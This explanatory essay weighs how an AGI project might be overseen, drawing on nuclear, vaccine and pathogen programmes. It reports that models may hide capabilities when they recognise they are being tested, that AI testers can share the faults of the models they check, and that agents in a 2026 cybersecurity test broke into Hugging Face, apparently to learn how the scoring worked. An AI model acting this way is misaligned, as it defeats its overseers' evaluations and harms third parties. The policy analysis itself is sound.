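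The board is the proposal's most important feature and probably its most fragile. The president would nominate its members and the Senate would confirm them, as with the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which had already lost its quorum when the proposal appeared. But if no large training run could begin without the AGI board's vote, losing its quorum would stop the project and give the president a strong reason to fill the empty seats. The president might still choose people who would approve anything, so the law would need to specify what expertise members must have. That is harder for AI than for nuclear safety, because researchers disagree about who counts as an expert on AI's largest risks.

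### Where AI differs from the older programmes

No existing test for advanced AI models compares with a vaccine trial, and a model may recognise that it is being tested and hide what it can do. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that developers cannot yet make a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025. Following the proposed rules would therefore probably mean long pauses.

The lesson from Covid vaccines, where a standard published in advance helped the FDA resist political pressure, applies less well to AI. A regulator can publish a standard for AI too, but a developer can more easily dispute whether it measures the right thing. The lesson from emergency reactor cooling applies more strongly, because an AGI project could also grow for years before anyone had a realistic test of its safety.

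A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can run it elsewhere without its safeguards. Health officials could stop the swine flu campaign in 1976 and prevent further harm, but a developer cannot recall a stolen or openly released model. This strengthens the case for testing before release rather than relying on monitoring afterwards. This argument is weaker for a model that stays on the developer's computers, because the developer can still switch it off. Even then, the danger may begin before release if someone steals the model during training or it escapes human control.

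AI also changes much faster than the older technologies. The large cooling test that the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) planned took about 15 years to reach its first run with nuclear fuel. If an AI test took even two years, the model would be obsolete by the time it finished. In 2025 OpenAI's policy required new safety tests at every doubling of effective compute, which combines computing power with improvements in algorithms. Anthropic's threshold was a fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's was sixfold. A hundredfold increase would trigger six rounds of testing at OpenAI, three at Anthropic and two at Google DeepMind.

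The speed of AI development strengthens the case for tying an overseer's money and staff to the amount of work it oversees, as Congress tied funding for ethics research to the genome project's budget. It also makes detailed technical rules that take years to write less useful, and the Naval Reactors model, which relies on proven designs, even harder to copy.

AI systems might do much of the inspectors' work, which nothing tested in the older programmes could do. This would ease the staff shortages that weakened oversight of reactors and pathogens. But AI systems could also speed up the research that needs checking. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that a 30-fold increase in the pace of development could require 30 times as many hours of human review. If the number of reviewers only doubled, each piece of work would get about 7 per cent of its former scrutiny, a much steeper fall than in the AEC's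 licensing work in the late 1960s.

An AI tester may also share the faults of the model it tests. Suppose human reviewers miss 20 per cent of dangerous faults and an AI tester misses 10 per cent. If their mistakes are unrelated, 2 per cent of the faults get past both. If the humans miss everything the AI misses, 10 per cent do, and the human review adds nothing. This is the common-cause problem that INSAG found in Japan's nuclear industry.

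Testing can itself cause harm. In July 2026 AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a research group that tests AI, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, and that the attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the test's scoring worked. It is unclear whether AI testers would make an AGI project safer. The lesson about independence still applies, but the testing software would have to be independent as well as the people.

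The last difference is that most people who can build an advanced AI model work for private companies. Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* argues that the American government, by contrast, started the atomic bomb project, ran it and understood the science. An AGI project would have to recruit many of the companies' experts, leaving fewer qualified people to serve as outside critics. The AEC faced the same shortage in the 1950s, which strengthens the warning about self-regulation.

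Centralisation would also reduce experts' bargaining power. Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* uses the Manhattan Project to argue that scientists have considerable influence and a duty to use it. Townhall reports that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI developers signed a letter calling for slower progress after the Hugging Face attack. At present, an unhappy researcher can leave for a competitor. If the government ran the only large project, a researcher who lost a security clearance might have nowhere else to do the work.

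### What comparisons with nuclear history can establish

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for governing AI from nuclear history. They differ on how similar the two technologies are, but Hatz finds that a comparison can be useful even when the similarity is weak. It can supply concepts, such as deterrence, that help describe a conflict. It can also show what has failed before, and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss by showing that governments once took similar ones seriously.

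A policy that worked for nuclear technology may fail for AI, and the reasons can be instructive. Nuclear inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, which helps them tell civilian fuel from weapons material. Inspectors at an AI data centre would find no similar physical trace of which computations it had run. Many of the works therefore favour controlling advanced chips, which inspectors can at least count.

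Lessons about organisations depend less on the technology. A manager who controls a safety team's budget can underfund the team whether it studies reactors or software. Hatz finds the works on domestic safety rules fairly optimistic that AI regulation can build on methods from nuclear power and other dangerous industries. These works still recommend changes to the methods, partly because the inner workings of AI models are hard to understand and companies control most of the information.

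This is reasonable, but the review cannot show how often nuclear comparisons mislead people. Hatz included only works that used nuclear history to make recommendations about AI, and excluded those that discussed the analogy without examining a nuclear case in enough depth. People who thought the comparison useless would have had little reason to write such a work.

Some of the reviewed researchers acknowledge deeper limits to these comparisons. Nobody can test how a different policy would have worked in the 1940s, and the invention of nuclear weapons is a single case with an incomplete record. Including programmes on spacecraft, vaccines and pathogens adds cases, but they aren't independent, because American agencies ran many of them and borrowed ideas from each other. Hatz also notes that earlier studies often looked to the 1940s, while more recent ones frequently draw on later treaties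 and safety rules. AI may be changing so quickly that the most useful comparison changes before researchers finish studying it.
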